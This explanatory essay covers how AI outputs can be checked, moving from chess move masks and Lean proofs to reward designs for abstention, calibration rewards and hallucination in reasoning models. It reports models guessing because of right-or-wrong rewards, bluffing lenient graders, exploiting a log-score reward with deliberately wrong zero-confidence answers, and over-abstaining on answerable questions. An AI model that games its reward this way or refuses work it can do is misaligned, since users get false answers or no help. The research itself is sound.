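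A fluent explanation isn't good evidence that a move is right. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles. She removed all mentions of the move from each explanation and had a model guess it from the position and the remaining text. When GPT-4.1-mini did the guessing, it recovered its original choice in 38% to 40% of cases, but the correct move in only 6% to 9%. Two other models recovered the chosen move less than 10% of the time, so the result depends heavily on which model guesses. In rook endings, explanations that used the expected chess vocabulary made the chosen move easier to guess, but the move was correct in only 9% of these cases, compared with 14% when the vocabulary was missing.

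With more work, a program could check some of this prose. It could test "the knight on c6 is pinned" by first converting it into a question about the board. It could not test "White's pieces work together well", because the rules of chess do not define working together.

### What makes legality checkable

A mask for chess moves works because legality has five properties:

- **The rules define it.** A move is legal if the rules allow it, and no further evidence could change that.
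- **The full state is available.** The program has the whole position, including details such as whether a player may still castle.
- **The check always ends.** For any move, the program reaches a yes or a no.
- **The check is cheap.** A program can run it at every move of millions of training games.
- **The check works before the move is complete.** The program can rule out an illegal move before the model has finished writing it.

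Most factual statements lack at least one of these. The table compares five kinds.

| Statement | Do rules define it? | Is the full state available? | Does the check always end? | Is it cheap? | Does it work in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum, such as 386 + 457 = 843 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person's date of birth | No | Only if a record exists | Yes, but perhaps with "not found" | Yes, given a record | Yes, given a record |
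| Who holds an office now | Mostly | Only if the record is up to date | Yes, but perhaps with an old answer | Yes, but it needs repeating | Yes, given a current record |
| What caused a war | No | No | No | No | No |
| A forecast | Yes, if the wording is precise | Not until the event | Only once the event is settled | Usually, after the event | No |

The sum meets every condition. Once the model has written "386 + 457 =", a program can calculate 843 and, at each step, mask every digit except the correct one. But this leaves the model only one possible answer, whereas the mask in chess usually leaves many legal moves. When a question has one right answer and a program can compute it, the developer might as well have the program write the answer. The model is still useful for working out which sum a problem calls for, but the mask does not check that.

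For a date of birth, calendar rules exclude 30 February but don't exclude any real date, so a mask would need a record of birthdays to block the wrong ones. For a person missing from the record, the mask would have to either block every date, including the correct one, or allow them all, which gives no protection against errors. If the record is wrong, the mask will enforce the error every time.

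Statements about who currently holds an office are closer to chess in one respect, because laws and formal appointments largely settle whether they are correct. But the answer changes. A chess program always has the current position because every move passes through it, whereas a minister can resign without the database being updated. A mask built on last month's record would then block the correct name and allow only the old one. These statements can therefore be checked if somebody maintains the record, and the check's quality depends on how quickly they update it.

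A claim such as "the alliance system caused the First World War" meets none of the conditions. Historians can agree on the treaties' dates and terms and still disagree about how much they mattered. No rule determines how large a contribution must be to count as a cause, and nobody can rerun 1914 without the alliances. A checker could still verify parts of an answer, such as the date of a treaty or whether a historian made a particular argument, so an answer that describes the disagreement is easier to check than one that picks a side.

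Forecasts are unusual because they can be impossible to check today and easy to check later. "The central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting" has no checkable answer until the meeting is over, and then anyone can look it up. A mask is no use here, but a score is possible. A common one, the Brier score, takes the probability p that the forecaster gave and computes

penalty = (p − outcome)²

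where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the average penalty works out as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. The score therefore rewards a forecaster for giving the probability it actually considers right. One event reveals little, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten, so the verdict on a forecaster takes many settled questions.

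### Formal proof is the closest case to legality

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians have formalised proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others.

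Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write such proofs. According to *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), a small core program called the kernel checks the proofs, and anyone can export a proof and check it independently. Like a chess program, the kernel has all the information it needs, because the code contains the definitions, the assumptions and every step of the proof. Checking a finished proof is also far easier than finding one. Although a program can check each step of a written proof, no program can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof exists.

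Valid steps also guarantee more in a formal proof than legal moves do in chess. A player can make only legal moves and still lose, but if every step of a proof is valid and the last line is the theorem, the theorem is proved. However, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement in the code, not that this statement means the same as the sentence in the accompanying paper.

A formal statement can differ in small ways from what a person takes it to mean. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns 0 wherever the ordinary answer would be negative, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a correct theorem about natural numbers in Lean. A reader who saw only the equation would call it false. An author may also write a theorem about all objects that meet certain conditions, but make a typo that renders the conditions contradictory. No object then meets them, so the theorem is trivially true.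 Lean would correctly accept the proof in both cases.

A large release of AI-written mathematics shows how much this gap can matter. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the company was releasing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add others later. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Three papers are too few to support a comparison, but a step-by-step check catches this kind of error.

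A paper's Lean code may not prove its main claim, however. According to a passage of the Xena post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but a different one. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that it does.

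The kernel can also have faults. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, an error that could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Independent checkers offer some protection, since a proof that exploits a bug in one program is unlikely to get past another. They don't help when the formal statement is the wrong one, because every checker would correctly accept a valid proof of it. Xena therefore advises readers to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. As of mid-November, nobody had done this systematically for the OpenAI papers.

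Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. Lean's kernel accepts all of the code, and no proof is left unfinished. But according to the collection, people still need to check whether the formal statements match the original ones.

This problem barely arises in chess, where a move in standard notation has only one meaning in a given position, but it arises with everyday factual claims just as it does in mathematics. Before a program can check "John Smith was born in 1950" against a register, something has to decide which John Smith the sentence is about and whether the model stated the date as fact or as part of a story. If either decision is wrong, the program may correctly assess a claim that the model didn't make.

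## What reward teaches a model to answer or to decline?

Matching a claim to a record is much easier when the question specifies what the claim must be about. For example, "In what year was Marie Curie born?" specifies both the person and the fact. If the developer has the answer (1867) on file, a program can compare the model's answer with it almost as easily as it checks a chess move. Among general-knowledge questions, those with one short answer on file are therefore about the closest to a game in how easily a program can check them.

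The comparison can happen only after the model has answered, so it works as a reward but not as a mask. Unlike a chess player, the model can also pass by saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. How often a trained model abstains depends on how the reward ranks abstaining against right and wrong answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Under that rule, a model with no information about someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores higher on average whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer always has some chance of being right.

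"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten tests used by prominent leaderboards score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may score worse than a hallucination. Ten tests are a small sample, but developers report scores on several of them when they release models.

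*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, despite making nearly four times as many errors. When both models were prompted to always guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

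Benchmark scores influence a model only indirectly, when developers use them to choose between models or training methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward, so every update favours guessing over abstaining.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would answer very few questions, so the practical problem is to get a model to decline the questions it would get wrong while still answering the others.

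### When does answering pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is more than 0 only if p > k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

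A developer can instead fix the cost of an error at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds a only if p > (1 + a)/2. Both formulas are cases of a general one:

threshold = (abstention reward − error reward) / (correct reward − error reward)

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
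| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The two rows with a threshold of 75% are the same reward on different scales. GRPO would produce identical updates from them, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

No formula can determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator, but a developer who trains with a single reward applies the same confidence threshold to both.

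### Separating abstentions from errors in GRPO

Suppose GRPO samples four replies to one question: a correct answer, an abstention and two errors. A binary reward gives 1 for the correct answer and −1 for everything else. A ternary reward gives 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the group's average (−0.5 for binary, −0.25 for ternary) leaves these values:

| Reply | Binary reward | Minus the average | Ternary reward | Minus the average |
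|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Error | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

Under the binary reward, the update discourages the abstention exactly as much as the invented answers. Under the ternary reward, it mildly encourages the abstention. (GRPO also divides by the spread, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

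The abstention comes out positive here because the group has more errors than correct answers. With two correct answers and one error, the average would be 0.25 and the abstention would come out at −0.25. This is the same 50% threshold as in the table, but the model's chance of being right is estimated from its own samples, so it doesn't have to report any confidence.

If the group contains only errors and abstentions, the binary reward gives every reply −1, so the model learns nothing, whereas the ternary reward pushes it towards abstaining. But if no reply in the group is an abstention, neither reward can encourage abstaining.

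### TruthRL: binary and ternary rewards compared

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained models with both rewards. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with up to 50 web pages for each one. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a larger language model compared each answer with the key. These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percent:

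| Training | Correct, with web pages | Wrong | Declined | Correct, from memory | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Imitating the answer key | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument implies. When the model answered from memory, this reward also led to more errors than no training. With web pages, the ternary model's accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the binary model's, and its error rate was 20.1 points lower. When the models answered from memory, the differences were 4.1 and 40.9 points. The ternary model is therefore the better choice in both settings unless an error does less than about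 a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The ternary model also declined mostly when it should have. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, it declined 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly. The binary model was wrong on nearly all the questions in this subset.

Wei and colleagues' main measure is truthfulness, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The ternary reward trains for the same quantity, so a high score is partly due to the choice of measure. But the ternary model still scored higher than the untrained model and the supervised methods when each abstention counted as plus or minus half a point. Two other judge models gave similar scores.

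On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and documents to consult answered 22.8% of questions correctly after binary training and 8.4% after ternary training. But the binary-trained model also answered 72.2% wrongly, so about one in four of its answers was right. The ternary reward, with its 50% threshold, is supposed to discourage answers this unreliable, so it doesn't suit someone who would want a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right.

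Changing the reward for abstaining moved the Llama model in the expected direction. With web pages, it got these results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced errors by another 3.6 points and correct answers by another 6.1, because the model had already stopped making most of its worst guesses.

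R-Tuning, an older alternative, teaches abstention by example. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times, and "I don't know" becomes the target answer if every attempt fails. On GSM8K mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The untrained model solved 83.0%, and the model trained with the ternary reward solved 84.6%. R-Tuning had evidently taught the model to decline questions in general. The ternary reward probably helped to prevent this by also penalizing needless abstention, which it scores below a correct answer from the same group.

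For long answers the choice of reward works out differently, because a model can leave out a doubtful sentence without declining the whole question.

### When a model learns to decline everything

Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two smaller models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options. A correct answer earned 1, an error earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

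| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5, abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training. If it could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy at a threshold of 50% would be to decline every question, and it declined most of them. At 65% it declined them all, much like the µRTS agents that stopped acting under a heavy penalty. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the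 highest threshold, and continued to answer most questions.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the results for Qwen are less encouraging. Before training, with the option to decline, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly. Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining lowered correct answers by almost ten percentage points, with almost no reduction in errors. A reward of 0.3 lowered correct answers by 17.4 points and errors by 17.0, a far greater loss of correct answers per error avoided than in TruthRL. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

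Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended questions from the MATH set. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers. With eight samples per question, that is about one abstention per 400 questions, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training, the model never declined, and 34% of its answers were wrong.

To make the model abstain sometimes, so that reinforcement learning could reward it for doing so, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on MedMCQA data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of the MATH problems right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. It made half as many errors as the original model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, its error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its share of correct answers was 31 points lower. Teaching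 a model to abstain at random can therefore also make it worse at what it does well.

### Can the prompt set the threshold?

A fixed reward trains a model to use one confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues instead propose "open rubric" questions, which state how answers will be scored, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. A model could then guess on a quiz but decline to answer a medical question.

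On SimpleQA, four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all declined more often when the stated threshold was higher. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than a model that declined every question would have, so they were still much too confident.

Stating the scoring rule also changed which methods looked worthwhile. A simple way to reduce errors is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. This method lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61% under ordinary grading, a drop that would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated penalty of 1 per error, the same method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

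Smaller models do not seem to follow such threshold rules. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But even with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

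The models responded to the option to decline but ignored the stakes, so the 91% alone does not show that they had become careful. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one. A model that applied the rule consistently would not do this unless the threshold itself changed its estimate of being right.

Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3, one of the open models, to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% against 31%). A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered more questions at lower thresholds. But both versions almost stopped abstaining when "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the question. At a threshold of 75%, the first version went from answering 1% of questions to more than 93%. A model can therefore learn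 to abstain in a way that depends on incidental wording, which a test with a single prompt would not reveal.

A separate program can also apply the threshold. In Moon's version, the program asks the model whether its answer is correct, uses labelled examples to convert the response into a probability, and releases the answer only if the probability is high enough. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of the released answers were right. Like a mask, this method guarantees that a stricter threshold never lets more answers through, but the probabilities can still be wrong. When Moon calibrated the program on one question set, TriviaQA, and applied it to the more obscure questions of PopQA at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than declining every question.

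### Rewarding accurate confidence

An outside threshold for answering or declining works better if the model accurately estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Right-or-wrong rewards don't encourage accurate estimates, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces an alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

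reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, the same penalty that works for forecasts. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out, a correct answer therefore earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q². A model that states 90% confidence gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 30% confidence, it gets 0.51 or −0.09.

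If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore p, the chance that the answer is right. The average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27.

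The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. The Brier score alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, just as it would to a correct answer with full confidence. With the correctness term added, the wrong answer earns 0 and the correct one earns 1.

The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score also rewards accurate probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit: it grows without bound as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Adding it to the correctness term gives an honest model an average of

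p + p·ln(p) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward is −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose unless it can be right at least about 65% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports this collapse on a toy task of predicting a numbered option. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always named an option that did not exist and stated zero confidence. Its calibration was nearly perfect, but its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, the model kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an average gap of only 0.02 between confidence and accuracy.

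*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on the logarithmic score to train models to express confidence in their answers to factual questions. The reward has no correctness term, so it gives models no reason to prefer right answers. It would leave the same loophole open if training could change the answers as well as the confidence.

RLCR never teaches a model to decline. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. This is a drawback for users who ignore the model's confidence score. But a user or program that reads the score can choose, after training, a threshold for accepting answers, whereas ternary training fixes the threshold in advance.

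### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards depend on the grader's verdict. Wei and colleagues instructed their grader to treat the answer key as always correct. If the key still lists last year's minister, a model that names the current one gets −1, when it would have scored higher by saying "I don't know". Training then teaches the model to withhold a true answer or repeat an outdated one.

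A correct answer can also be marked wrong when the key is right but worded differently. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the question was how many times the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The key was a full sentence stating that she never had, and the model answered "0". The judge model marked this correct, but a program that checks for matching text would have marked it wrong.

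When Wei and colleagues trained with a simple rule-based checker in place of the judge, the model got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong and none right, and declined the rest. This can happen when the checker rejects too many correct answers. If it accepts only a share r of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, an answer with probability p of being right earns credit with probability p × r. With a 50% threshold and an r of 0.6, the model must be more than 83% likely to be right for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining. If r is 0.5 or less, answering never has a higher expected reward, even when the model is certain to be right.

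Checker errors do more harm when the threshold for answering is strict. At a 90% threshold, a checker that rejects one correct answer in ten removes any gain from answering, even for a model that is always right. A developer who wants a very cautious model therefore needs an especially reliable checker.

A language model usually grades short answers better than a text-matching program does. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies, with the AI model Claude as a second rater. A language-model grader agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time, and a text-matching program 83.8%. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which rewards bluffing.

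Even a perfect grader doesn't prevent a model from declining questions it could answer. At a stated threshold of 75%, Moon's first fine-tuned model declined about 94% of the questions where the original model's estimated probability of a correct answer was above the threshold.

Some of these mistakes seem to arise because a model makes poor use of information it already has. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention. Answering had a clearly larger advantage on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, but it was still the stronger tendency on 27% of the unanswerable ones. In the affected models, some components strengthened the tendency to answer early on, and others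 counteracted it too late and too weakly.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activity of these components, using questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. Its decisions about whether to answer were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference, and it wrongly declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often.

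## Has training on checkable tasks made models more accurate about facts?

Developers trained the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, mainly with rewards for correct mathematics and working code. This training could also improve factual accuracy if it taught a model to check its work in general. But solving algebra problems doesn't teach a model facts such as people's birthdays, and a reward based only on whether an answer is right encourages guessing in any subject.

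### Early reasoning models made more factual errors

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the University of Washington compared two open reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. They used six sets of questions that call for long answers, such as a person's biography. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence to measure factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supported. GPT-4o also judged which of the two models' answers was more helpful.

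| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | How often the judge preferred it to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

The hallucination rate, here the share of claims without support, was 13 percentage points higher for QwQ than for Qwen and 10 points higher for R1 than for V3. Both reasoning models did worse on all six question sets. QwQ gave more supported facts per answer, so it may have lost some precision by attempting more detail. That can't explain R1's result, because R1 gave fewer supported facts than V3.

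The judge still preferred the reasoning models' answers. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the training concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected factuality, but their comparison doesn't test this hypothesis.

OpenAI's reasoning models also got worse for a while. On SimpleQA's short questions, o1 hallucinated 44% of the time, o3 51% and o4-mini 79%, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. All three are reasoning models, so these figures don't show the effect of adding reasoning training. o4-mini's smaller size probably explains part of its high rate.

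### Can right-or-wrong rewards cause hallucinations?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, looked for a cause in the way reinforcement learning updates a model. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and the model is correct with probability p. In the simplest policy gradient method, a wrong answer produces no update and a correct one produces an update of size g. The average update is then p × g, with a variance of p(1 − p) × g². Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives

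relative noise = √((1 − p) / p)

This value is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. On hard questions, the model therefore gets no signal from most attempts and a large update from an occasional success, which makes training unstable.

The second argument is that a model must keep trying a wide range of answers, many of them false, to find the rare correct ones. The third is that a model gets no training signal if it always gives the same wrong answer, as happens in GRPO when every sample is wrong.

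These arguments explain why a model might fail to learn a correct answer, but they do less to explain why it would start to miss questions it used to answer correctly. The reward also has the same mathematical properties in algebra, where training made R1 far more accurate, so something else must account for the difference between subjects. One possible cause is that models get no credit for abstaining. In the TruthRL experiments, a model answering from memory gave wrong answers more often after it was trained on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward.

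Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. Most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. A reward for the final answer can't penalise such a step directly, and reinforces it whenever the answer happens to be right.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Their remedy is called Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, or FSPO. It requires questions that come with evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with the evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. Remarks like "Wait" get 0. The reward for the whole output is

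reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the average sentence score

A correct answer with four sentences that score 1, 1, 0 and −1 thus earns 1.25.

FSPO then modifies GRPO, which normally uses the reward to make all the tokens in an output more likely or all of them less likely. FSPO reverses that change for any sentence whose own score conflicts with it. If the model reaches a wrong answer through three true sentences and one false one, the update can make the true sentences more likely and only the false one less likely.

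Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct or truthful answers before and after this training. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, and HaluEval requires the model to choose the correct answer from two options.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
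|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Part of these gains must come from ordinary reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the step checks, Li and Ng trained the Qwen base model on the same data once with plain GRPO and once with the sentence scores in the reward but no reversal. FSPO did better than both of these models on HaluEval and MATH-500, the two tests used for this comparison. Increasing the number of factual questions to 4,000 or 8,000 did not help further, and gave mediocre results on HaluEval.

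FSPO is the strongest evidence here that checking can improve factual accuracy without making a model worse at mathematics. However, its checker measures whether a source text supports a statement, so the method works for facts that a developer can match with a reliable document. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also attributes much of the hallucination in small reasoning models to their chain of thought, and it develops step-level rewards for these models.

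### What the comparisons cannot separate

Li and Ng blame reinforcement learning, but in four of their six pairs, the reasoning model had not been trained with it. DeepSeek made these four distilled models by training smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning. On TruthfulQA, R1 scored 8 points lower than V3, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30 points lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Imitation may therefore have lowered accuracy more than reinforcement learning did.

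Some of the distilled models' scores are also too low for ignorance to explain. Guessing at random between HaluEval's two possible answers would score about 50%, but the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.6%, perhaps because many of its replies didn't give a usable answer. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, so not every reasoning model did worse than an ordinary one.

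Although DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, it trained them differently afterwards, and R1 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Either difference could affect accuracy.

Testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off separates the effect of writing out a chain of thought from the effect of learning to reason. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this on a difficult set of questions. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 (75.8% without and 76.8% with). So writing out a chain of thought doesn't seem to cause the extra errors. Learning to reason doesn't have to cause them either, since Chen and colleagues made a small Llama model more accurate by training it to reason with a reward that included factual precision.

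More reasoning did not always reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of the time with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. Both models made more claims at higher effort, which gave them more opportunities for error.

Researchers still disagree about how the training itself affects hallucination. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples tended to increase hallucination when used alone, while a full course of both reduced it. It contrasts this work with Li and Ng's finding that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. The evidence indicates that training on mathematics and code does not reliably make a model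 more accurate about facts, and that some versions have made models less accurate.

### How often do models of late 2026 get facts wrong?

AA-Omniscience tests what models know without web search or other tools. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate has an unusual definition:

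hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one.

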